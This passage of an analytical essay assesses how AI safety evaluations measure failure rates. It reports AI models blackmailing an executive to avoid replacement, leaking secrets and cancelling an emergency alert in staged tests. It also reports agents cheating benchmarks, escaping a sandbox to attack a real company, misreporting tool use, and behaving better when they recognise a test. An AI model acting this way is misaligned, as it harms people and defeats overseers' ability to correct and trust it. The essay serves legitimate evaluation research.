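| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
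| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% | 76% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

The prompts were tuned on two Claude models, which could have put Claude at a disadvantage, just as prompts written to fool BERT disadvantaged BERT. There is little sign of a large disadvantage, since both Gemini models blackmailed about as often as Opus 4. Anthropic sees the behaviour's appearance in models from several developers as evidence of a general risk. It adds that a similar search aimed at other companies' models might have found scenarios in which those models behaved worse than Claude.

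The control is the most useful part of the design. When the researchers removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and Llama 4 Maverick leaked the blueprints once. So compromising emails alone don't lead to blackmail at any noticeable rate, though 100 runs without blackmail are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Small changes to the scenario had large effects. When the researchers gave Opus 4 eight different goals in the blueprint scenario, it leaked in 2% of runs if the goal was to put ethical principles first and in 84% if it was to protect individual autonomy. Direct instructions reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it. With both a threat and a goal conflict, telling Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut blackmail from 96% to 37%. Telling it not to disclose confidential information cut leaks from 96% to 75%.

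In a harsher scene, Kyle is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the alert to the emergency services. Seven of ten models cancelled it in more than half of their runs. The researchers had first excluded any model that cancelled more than 1% of alerts when the scene gave it no reason to let Kyle die, because such a model had probably misunderstood the scene. LoopBench could have used a similar filter for its unsolvable puzzles.

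Anthropic knew of no such case in any real deployment, and wrote that its research "in no way suggested that models have a penchant for blackmailing people spontaneously". It conceded that real agents usually have more than two options, and suggested that placing all the important facts close together may have made the models more likely to use them. But it concluded that current safety training doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour, and advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little oversight.

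The results support an existence claim very well, and a susceptibility claim for each particular scene.

### When the model recognises a test

Anthropic also tested whether the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought the scenario was real. In a notice added to the replacement scenario, the researchers told Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment and should first deliberate over which. They then ran the scenario 500 times.

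| What the model concluded | Share of runs | Blackmail in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Real deployment | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| Evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | – |

Anthropic suggests that staged tests may underestimate misbehaviour, because the model misbehaved more when it called the scene real. It also suggests that models without such a notice may assume the scene is real, since only the runs labelled "real" reproduced the earlier high rates.

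The second suggestion doesn't fit the numbers well. Without the notice, Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only the threat and in 96% when it also had a conflicting goal. With the notice, the overall rate was at most 30%, assuming every undecided run ended in blackmail. Even in the runs where the model decided that the scene was real, the rate was well below the rates without the notice. Being told to think about tests may make a model more careful whatever it concludes.

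The first suggestion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and could not randomly assign what it believed. A model already likely to blackmail may also be more likely to write that the stakes are real. Anthropic also warns that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's behaviour. A more informative test would vary the realism of the scene itself, for example by burying the affair among thousands of dull emails, to see whether the blackmail rate rises or falls.

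Recognition can distort a ranking as well as a rate. If a model treats a share *t* of the runs as tests, its measured failure rate is

*t* × p<sub>test</sub> + (1 − *t*) × p<sub>real</sub>

where p<sub>test</sub> and p<sub>real</sub> are its failure rates when it does and doesn't treat the scene as a test. Suppose two models never misbehave in what they take to be a test. The first misbehaves 20% of the time otherwise but spots 90% of tests, so it scores 2%. The second misbehaves only 10% of the time but spots 20% of tests, so it scores 8%. The more dangerous model looks four times safer.

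Needham and colleagues measured recognition more directly in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from an evaluation, and the models did clearly better than chance. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues object to the paper's title. They argue that sorting transcripts is a different task from noticing that one is being tested, just as an image classifier can separate indoor from outdoor photographs without any information about where its own computer is. The objection is fair, but if a model can pick out test transcripts when asked, the text contains cues that could also affect its behaviour when it isn't asked.

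### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* is the most thorough criticism of staged scenarios. Its authors work in the field themselves, at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The paper is about research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a model's developers or users don't want.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Episodes such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan excited researchers. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting them. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in work on scheming: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming,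 and language that credits models with intentions.

They object that the blackmail scenario removes other options and puts the model under pressure, much as Nim's trainers hinted at the right sign. The scenario shows that models can produce harmful behaviour, but in their view it provides little evidence of whether models tend to do so in less contrived settings, or how often they would. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't predict behaviour off stage.

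They also argue that many scenarios look alarming only because of the story. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better will sometimes recommend the first and sometimes the second, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They want researchers to test whether the same inconsistency appears when the story is harmless.

Some of this fits Anthropic's study poorly. Its control condition shows that the threat or the goal conflict causes the blackmail, and blackmail in 96 of 100 runs is more than an anecdote. Following instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when nobody had assigned it a goal. But Anthropic had no equivalent of the dessert test. If models abandoned constraints equally often whether or not breaking them caused harm, the scenario would mostly be measuring how they handle conflicts.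 That would be worrying for another reason, since a safe model should give much more weight to a constraint that protects someone from ruin than to one about dessert.

The usual defence of staged scenarios is that a severe failure doesn't have to be common to matter. If one sabotaged alarm can kill someone, showing that a model can sabotage one at all is enough to justify action.

Summerfield and colleagues stress replication because a single incident can be ambiguous. A tennis player who calls one good serve out, for example, may have cheated or made a mistake. They reject the idea that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence. They also argue that a model that can scheme is less dangerous if it has no tendency to, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

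The demand for replication is right, and Anthropic largely meets it with repeated runs and public code. The argument from compliance is less reassuring, because Opus 4 still blackmailed in 37% of runs after being told not to. The remaining dispute is about what follows from showing that a behaviour can occur. That evidence can justify precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm, such as Anthropic's recommendation that a person approve any irreversible action. It doesn't show whether blackmail deserves more of a company's safety budget than, say, agents that delete the wrong files, because that depends on how often each happens.

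By 2026, evidence that agents can cause serious harm no longer came only from staged scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an incident in July in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke out of their isolated environment and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. A month later, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

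### Generalising across scaffolds and situations

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) sets out two conditions that a test must meet before anyone can use it to predict how deployed agents behave. The first, scaffold-generalisation, requires results to hold when the model runs inside the scaffolds that people really use. A scaffold is the software around a model that feeds it information, gives it tools and memory, and carries out its commands. The second, situation-generalisation, requires results to hold across the range of real situations that the prediction covers.

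They mainly criticise a simpler kind of test, in which a model reads a dilemma a few lines long and says what it would do. In their example, the model reads that its developer will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then says whether it would. A real agent would have to infer this from a cluttered workspace containing lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a new model, and nobody would list its options. It could also take many small steps, see the result of each one and adjust.

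Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young collect suggestive evidence against scaffold-generalisation, though they call it preliminary. In several studies, models that refused harmful requests in chat carried them out as agents. Other examples concern ability more than safety. In one, a scaffold raised success on an arithmetic game from about 7% to 74%. Such examples show that scaffolds change what a model can do, but they do not show that scaffolds change which of two models is safer.

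They consider Anthropic's scenarios much better than questionnaires because the scenarios test agents, but write that such work still does "not demonstrate construct validity". Anthropic's own results allow a rough check of both conditions.

There is little evidence on how scaffolds affect the results. Anthropic first saw the blackmail when Sonnet 3.6 was operating a real desktop, taking screenshots and clicking through an email program. That was too slow for hundreds of runs, so in the comparison of 16 models the researchers supplied the emails as structured text. The behaviour therefore appeared in two quite different set-ups, which strengthens the claim that it exists in that model. It doesn't show whether the rates or the ranking of models would be the same in the desktop version, let alone in the many scaffolds that other companies build.

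There is more evidence on whether results carry over between situations. Across the 16 models, the two blackmail columns in the table above have a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation between the first blackmail column and the leaking column is 0.57, with a rough 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.85. Models that misbehave more in one scene therefore tend to do so in the other, but there are large exceptions. Qwen3-235B blackmailed in 9% of runs and leaked in 76%. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80% of runs with an assigned goal and in none without one. The columns differ in both pressures and stories, which may explain some of these discrepancies, but real situations differ in both ways too. One team wrote the scenes, with the same cast and much the same plot, so agreement with an independent test would probably be lower.

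Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose that researchers train "model organisms", models known to show a certain bad behaviour, and check that the test detects them in various scaffolds and situations. Researchers should also include models known to behave well, because a test that flags every model would detect every model organism too. The method works best for failures that a model doesn't conceal. It would suit looping, since Pipis and colleagues in effect made a model organism when they put endless loops into a model's training data. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that a model organism that misbehaves openly is a poor stand-in for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

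Fixes have to meet the same conditions. As with inoculation by fine-tuning, a model trained on blackmail scenes might improve only on scenes of that type. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite as a warning the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave a misaligned model standard safety training and found that it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

A convincing test of whether training has fixed a harmful behaviour would use held-out scenarios whose harm, goal and scaffold differ from those in the training set. Even success on those wouldn't be conclusive, because training on staged scenarios could teach a model to recognise staging. That would lower its failure rate on every held-out scenario without changing its behaviour in real use. Researchers would have to measure how often the model recognises staging before and after training, and include held-out scenarios that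 it can't readily distinguish from real use.

### Tests of cheating

Researchers can also give an agent an ordinary task and leave a dishonest shortcut open. They call it reward hacking when the agent satisfies the scoring rule but defeats the purpose of the task. This kind of test doesn't need plot elements such as a villain or an affair, so a model has less to treat as fiction. Researchers still have to decide what counts as cheating. Summerfield and colleagues criticise an earlier study of chess-playing models because its definition of hacking included unexpected moves, which could simply be bad ones.

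Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants known shortcuts in programming tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without a human or model judge. This automatic detection covers only the planted shortcuts, and an agent may find others.

Cheating rates also depend heavily on the instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more after a warning. However, the 1,518 runs amount to one attempt per model, task and prompt, so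 a single model's increase may come from only one or two tasks.

### What Gray Swan's ranking supports

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. This benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that each variant ran five times.

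| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The ranking supports the claim that one model is more susceptible than another when their scores are far apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats much more readily than GPT-6.2 Astra on these scenarios, and chance can't plausibly explain the 62-point gap. The ranking also shows that not all current agents cheat frequently, which is useful to know after Constantin (2026) reported, in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, that all five models in a British test had cheated.

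The order of neighbouring models is much less certain. The interval around Opus 5.5's 4.1% runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches the scores of GPT-6.2 Sol on one side and Gemini 4 Neon on the other. Those scores also have margins of error. If every scenario had exactly five runs, Astra's 0.8% would be one case of cheating in 125 runs.

The average also doesn't show how a model's failures are distributed across scenarios. Faisal describes the rates as shares of scenarios, but Gray Swan defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. A score of 4% could belong to a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24, or to one that cheats occasionally in all of them. The first model's cheating is easier to predict, and its developer may be able to fix the specific fault behind it.

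It is also unclear what the scenarios have in common. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. This is a failure, but carelessness could explain it as easily as a tendency to game the score, and the two need different remedies.

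A low cheating rate doesn't make a model safe in general. Google's newest models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Low cheating rates could also be partly due to the leading models being better at noticing that a task is a test. The ranking alone isn't enough to distinguish this from honesty.

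Gray Swan keeps its test items private to avoid contamination, but this also prevents outsiders from finding faulty items, which they can do in LoopBench's published examples. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest, but AI developers are also among the customers for its private testing.

Gray Swan chose the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the 0.8% figure is not an estimate of how often GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in real work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found severe cases of overstated success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.

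## Failure rates in ordinary use

To turn benchmark scores into a failure rate for ordinary use, an evaluator has to weight the model's failure rate on each kind of request, f, by that kind's share of use, s:

R = s<sub>1</sub>f<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub>f<sub>2</sub> + s<sub>3</sub>f<sub>3</sub> + …

A failure-inducing benchmark measures f for one kind of prompt. Suppose 0.1% of requests resemble LoopBench's prompts and the other 99.9% resemble the SuperGPQA exam questions. The 0.1% is invented, but the loop rates in this example come from Duan and colleagues.

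| Model | LoopBench-like requests add | Exam-like requests add | Overall loop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.1% of 62% = 0.06 points | 99.9% of 7.5% = 7.49 points | About 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off | 0.1% of 6.7% = 0.007 points | Between 0 and about 1.5 points | Between 0.007% and about 1.5% |

Nearly all of the first model's loops come from the exam questions. Halving its LoopBench rate would lower the overall rate by only 0.03 points. LoopBench-like requests would have to make up about 11% of use to cause half of the loops.

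Claude Opus 4.1 didn't loop on any of the 200 exam questions, so its overall rate of looping could be anywhere from once in 15,000 replies to once in 67. Testing it on more LoopBench prompts wouldn't narrow this range. To show that the exam questions add no more loops than the LoopBench prompts do, a researcher would need about 45,000 exam replies with no loops.

Exam questions only approximate real requests, and both models are old, so the example is weak evidence about current products. Better estimates require records of real use.

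### Loops in Meta's coding agents

In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured how often the coding agents that developers use at Meta go wrong. They first sorted the problems found in hundreds of sessions that developers had marked with a "Dislike" button. They then had a language model look for the same types of problems in 42,807 sessions, sampled at random from five weeks of use, whether or not anyone had complained.

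| Problem | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Agent didn't follow instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeated errors in using tools | 14.02% |
| Changes that nobody requested | 6.62% |
| Loops | 5.21% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

The loops include repeated attempts to fix an error the agent had introduced itself, and endless edits to resolve a conflict between two versions of a file. One sign of a loop is the same or a similar command three times in a row. That standard is much looser than LoopBench's, so the 5.21% is not directly comparable with LoopBench scores. But it shows that agents get stuck during real work, on tasks not designed to trap them.

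The language model that labelled the sessions also makes mistakes. Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80%, meaning that at least 80% of the sessions it flags must really contain the problem. The true rate also depends on recall, the share of real cases that it catches:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

At 80% precision, the true loop rate would be 4.2% if the labelling model caught every loop and 8.3% if it caught half. The team set a minimum for precision but not for recall.

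Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 looped in 2.18% of sessions, and those on Claude Opus 4.5 in 3.59%. The gap is far too large to be chance, but developers may have given the two models different work, so it doesn't prove that Opus is more prone to looping. If both models looped on 1% of easy jobs and 6% of hard ones, and a quarter of Sonnet's jobs and half of Opus's were hard, their overall rates would be 2.25% and 3.5%, close to the real figures. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same prompts, so it can be better evidence about susceptibility than records of real use.

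Nanda and colleagues also built a system that watches for these problems and sends the agent a corrective message. In sessions that needed only one message, agents recovered from 908 of 963 reasoning problems (94%), the category that includes loops. A language model judged whether an agent had recovered by reading its next 15 steps. Some of these agents would probably have recovered without help, and the 94% doesn't measure how many. Stronger evidence comes from a 15-day experiment in which the system ran on a random half of the traffic. The system reduced failed tool calls, tokens per session and how often engineers had to step in.

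### Repetition in tasks not designed to cause it

Agents also repeat themselves on benchmarks built for other purposes. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a fast model that scores the available actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. Jev played three kinds of text game: household chores, finding objects with a map, and cooking. Each game lasted at most 100 actions.

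The researchers counted a repeated step when Jev took the same action at least three times in what appeared to be the same situation. In one game, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in a microwave. Jev put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave.

| Game | Tasks with repeated steps | Failures among those | Failures among the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
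| Household chores | 44 of 134 | 30 | 0 of 90 |
| Map | 64 of 100 | 61 | 0 of 36 |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 44 | 2 of 49 |

Almost every failure involved repetition, but Jev still completed 24 of the 159 tasks in which it repeated steps. A detector that treated all repetition as failure would have misclassified those 24.

Making Jev switch to its next-best action instead of repeating one cut the number of repeated steps in the map game from 5,462 to 42, but raised its success rate only from 39% to 62%. The success rate reached 97% when a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, took over for up to two actions each time a loop began. Much of the repetition therefore resulted from having no good next step, as it did in the Gemma models, which replaced loops with endless attempts to recall a fact after they were edited.

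These rates don't generalize to other agents. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote out its reasoning before each action, completed all 334 tasks. The rates also don't measure how often Jev would loop in ordinary use, because the games are a selected set of tasks.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers want to know a model's failure rate before they release it, when no records of its use exist. OpenAI has long tested new models on "challenging prompts", real requests that led its earlier models to misbehave. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are "not representative of average production traffic".

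OpenAI described an alternative in December 2025 and published a larger study in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay old conversations with the new model:

1. They take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
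3. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind becomes the forecast.
4. After the release, the same grading model checks real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on seven of the nine kinds of prohibited content that both methods covered.

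| Prohibited content | Failure rate on challenging prompts | Forecast from replay, per 100,000 replies | Actual rate, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

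The failure rate on challenging prompts was about 1,200 times the rate in real conversations for violence, but only about 60 times for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would turn these scores into failure rates in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of zero on the challenging prompts for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, but it still produced extremist content and helped with non-violent wrongdoing in real conversations. The challenging prompts target the weaknesses of older models, and a new model can have different ones.

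Scores on the challenging prompts put the nine kinds of content in roughly the same order as the actual rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation for the replay forecasts was 0.93.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether each method could predict if a problem would become more or less common with a new release. In the 13 cases where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. Three of the six mistakes with challenging prompts involved extremism. Every model had scored 0% on the extremism prompts, so they couldn't reveal any change.

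Replay did less well against the simple forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, replay gave the better forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 of the 20 kinds, and replay was closer for 8 of those. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from its predecessor, which is also when developers most need a forecast.

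The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, no error would have exceeded about 2.5-fold.

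Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. The researchers prompted GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from evaluations. It classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for traditional tests.

The 20 kinds of misbehaviour do not include looping, but a loop detector could check the same replies with little extra work. It might still miss many loops, because the main study excluded coding agents, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. In a separate experiment on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another model imitated the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier responses. A model used to distinguish real sessions from imitations did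 no better than chance.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers usually can't replay a company's conversations, because those are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had received free access to ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

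Five OpenAI models each wrote new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. The failure rates in these replies were typically within a factor of three of the real ones, which is good for data two or three years old. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools. Most WildChat conversations are short and few resemble an agent's work, so the method would probably be poor at predicting the loops that Nanda and colleagues found.

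Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, a tool from Anthropic that stages invented conversations to tempt a model to deceive people, resist oversight or help with misuse. For 11 models, the ranking by Petri score was almost identical to the ranking by how often the models misbehaved on WildChat, with a correlation of 0.97.

This is encouraging for comparing models with staged tests. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than the serious misbehaviour it is meant to detect. Newer models also tended to do better on both measures, so general progress could explain much of the agreement.

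### Running the same prompt many times

One good reply doesn't prove a prompt is safe, because the next may be different. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each at temperature 0, a setting at which online services often still give slightly different replies. A language model then labelled every reply.

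Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, failed in 19.5% of replies, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed in 7.8%. In an earlier test with only three replies per prompt, their safety scores were almost identical, at 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. Broadwater concludes that testing each prompt only a few times can hide large differences between models.

Repetition alone can't explain this result, because more replies make an average more precise without raising or lowering it. The three-reply test gave half a point to a reply that didn't clearly refuse a harmful request. Scored that way, Gemma's 9,000 replies would average about 0.88. With the 270 replies in the three-reply test, chance would rarely move that average by more than 0.03, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

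Repeated runs help find prompts that fail only occasionally. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing three runs in a row, but only a 13% chance of passing 100.

The comparison between the two models also depends on what counts as a failure. Gemma failed about four times as often as gpt-oss-20b when Broadwater counted only harmful replies, and 11 times as often when unclear refusals counted too. Counting gibberish as well reduced the ratio to 2.5, because 6% of gpt-oss-20b's replies were gibberish and Gemma produced almost none. The definition of gibberish includes "repetitive nonsense", so some of those replies may have been loops.

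Broadwater converts the rates into about 19,500 and 7,800 failures per 100,000 requests. These numbers apply only to someone who sends requests like the 90 test prompts, most of which ask for something harmful. In the formula for R, Broadwater has measured f very precisely for an unusual kind of request, but the share of ordinary use made up of such requests is still unknown.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

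Even a large sample of ordinary requests can miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that replaying a million conversations probably won't reveal a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. But if each request has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing that failure, a service that handles a billion requests should expect about 100 cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a small test in which none occur. A prompt that has produced only safe replies may still have a small chance p of producing a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate p for every prompt in the test and look at the highest values. As the number of prompts n grows, the worst prompt in the set tends to become more dangerous, and its p roughly follows

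−log p = C × n<sup>−k</sup>

where C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest values in the test. In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the factor between them is 0.75. The other rows continue the pattern.

| Number of prompts | −log<sub>10</sub> p for the worst prompt | Its chance of failing |
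|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about 50-fold, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

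Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating replies. In a smaller test with full replies, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's chance of causing a failure would exceed 50%. Forecasting looping would also require full replies, because no single sentence defines a loop.

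The method can allow for a larger number of requests, but it assumes that they will be of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues name two likely causes of a change in what people ask: attackers who adjust their prompts to the model, and ordinary users who find new uses for it.

### What usage records miss

Records of real use also miss some failures. Many users don't report a failure, and a classifier that checks every conversation finds only the kinds of failure it was designed to detect. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unfamiliar failures by having a reasoning model examine how users respond. But there is no response to examine if a user closes the window after the model produces several pages of repeated digits.

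The number of recorded failures also depends on how users adapt to a model. Suppose people send a model 1,000 long divisions a day and it loops on 30% of them. If most users notice and switch to a calculator, leaving 10 requests a day, the number of recorded loops will fall from 300 to 3 although the model hasn't changed. A benchmark with fixed prompts would still detect the weakness. When a model improves, recorded failures can rise, because people may start to give it longer and harder jobs on which it fails more often.

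Usage figures are hard to check because outsiders can't inspect the Meta sessions or the ChatGPT conversations. Even the developer may see only some of the usage, since Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Average failure rates are least useful when an attacker chooses the prompts. A prompt that makes a model loop 90% of the time adds almost nothing to R if it accounts for only one in a billion ordinary requests, but an attacker can send it thousands of times. A provider facing attackers therefore needs to know the highest failure rate that any prompt can cause. A benchmark built by searching for bad prompts estimates this better than a random sample of ordinary requests does, although an attacker may find a worse prompt.
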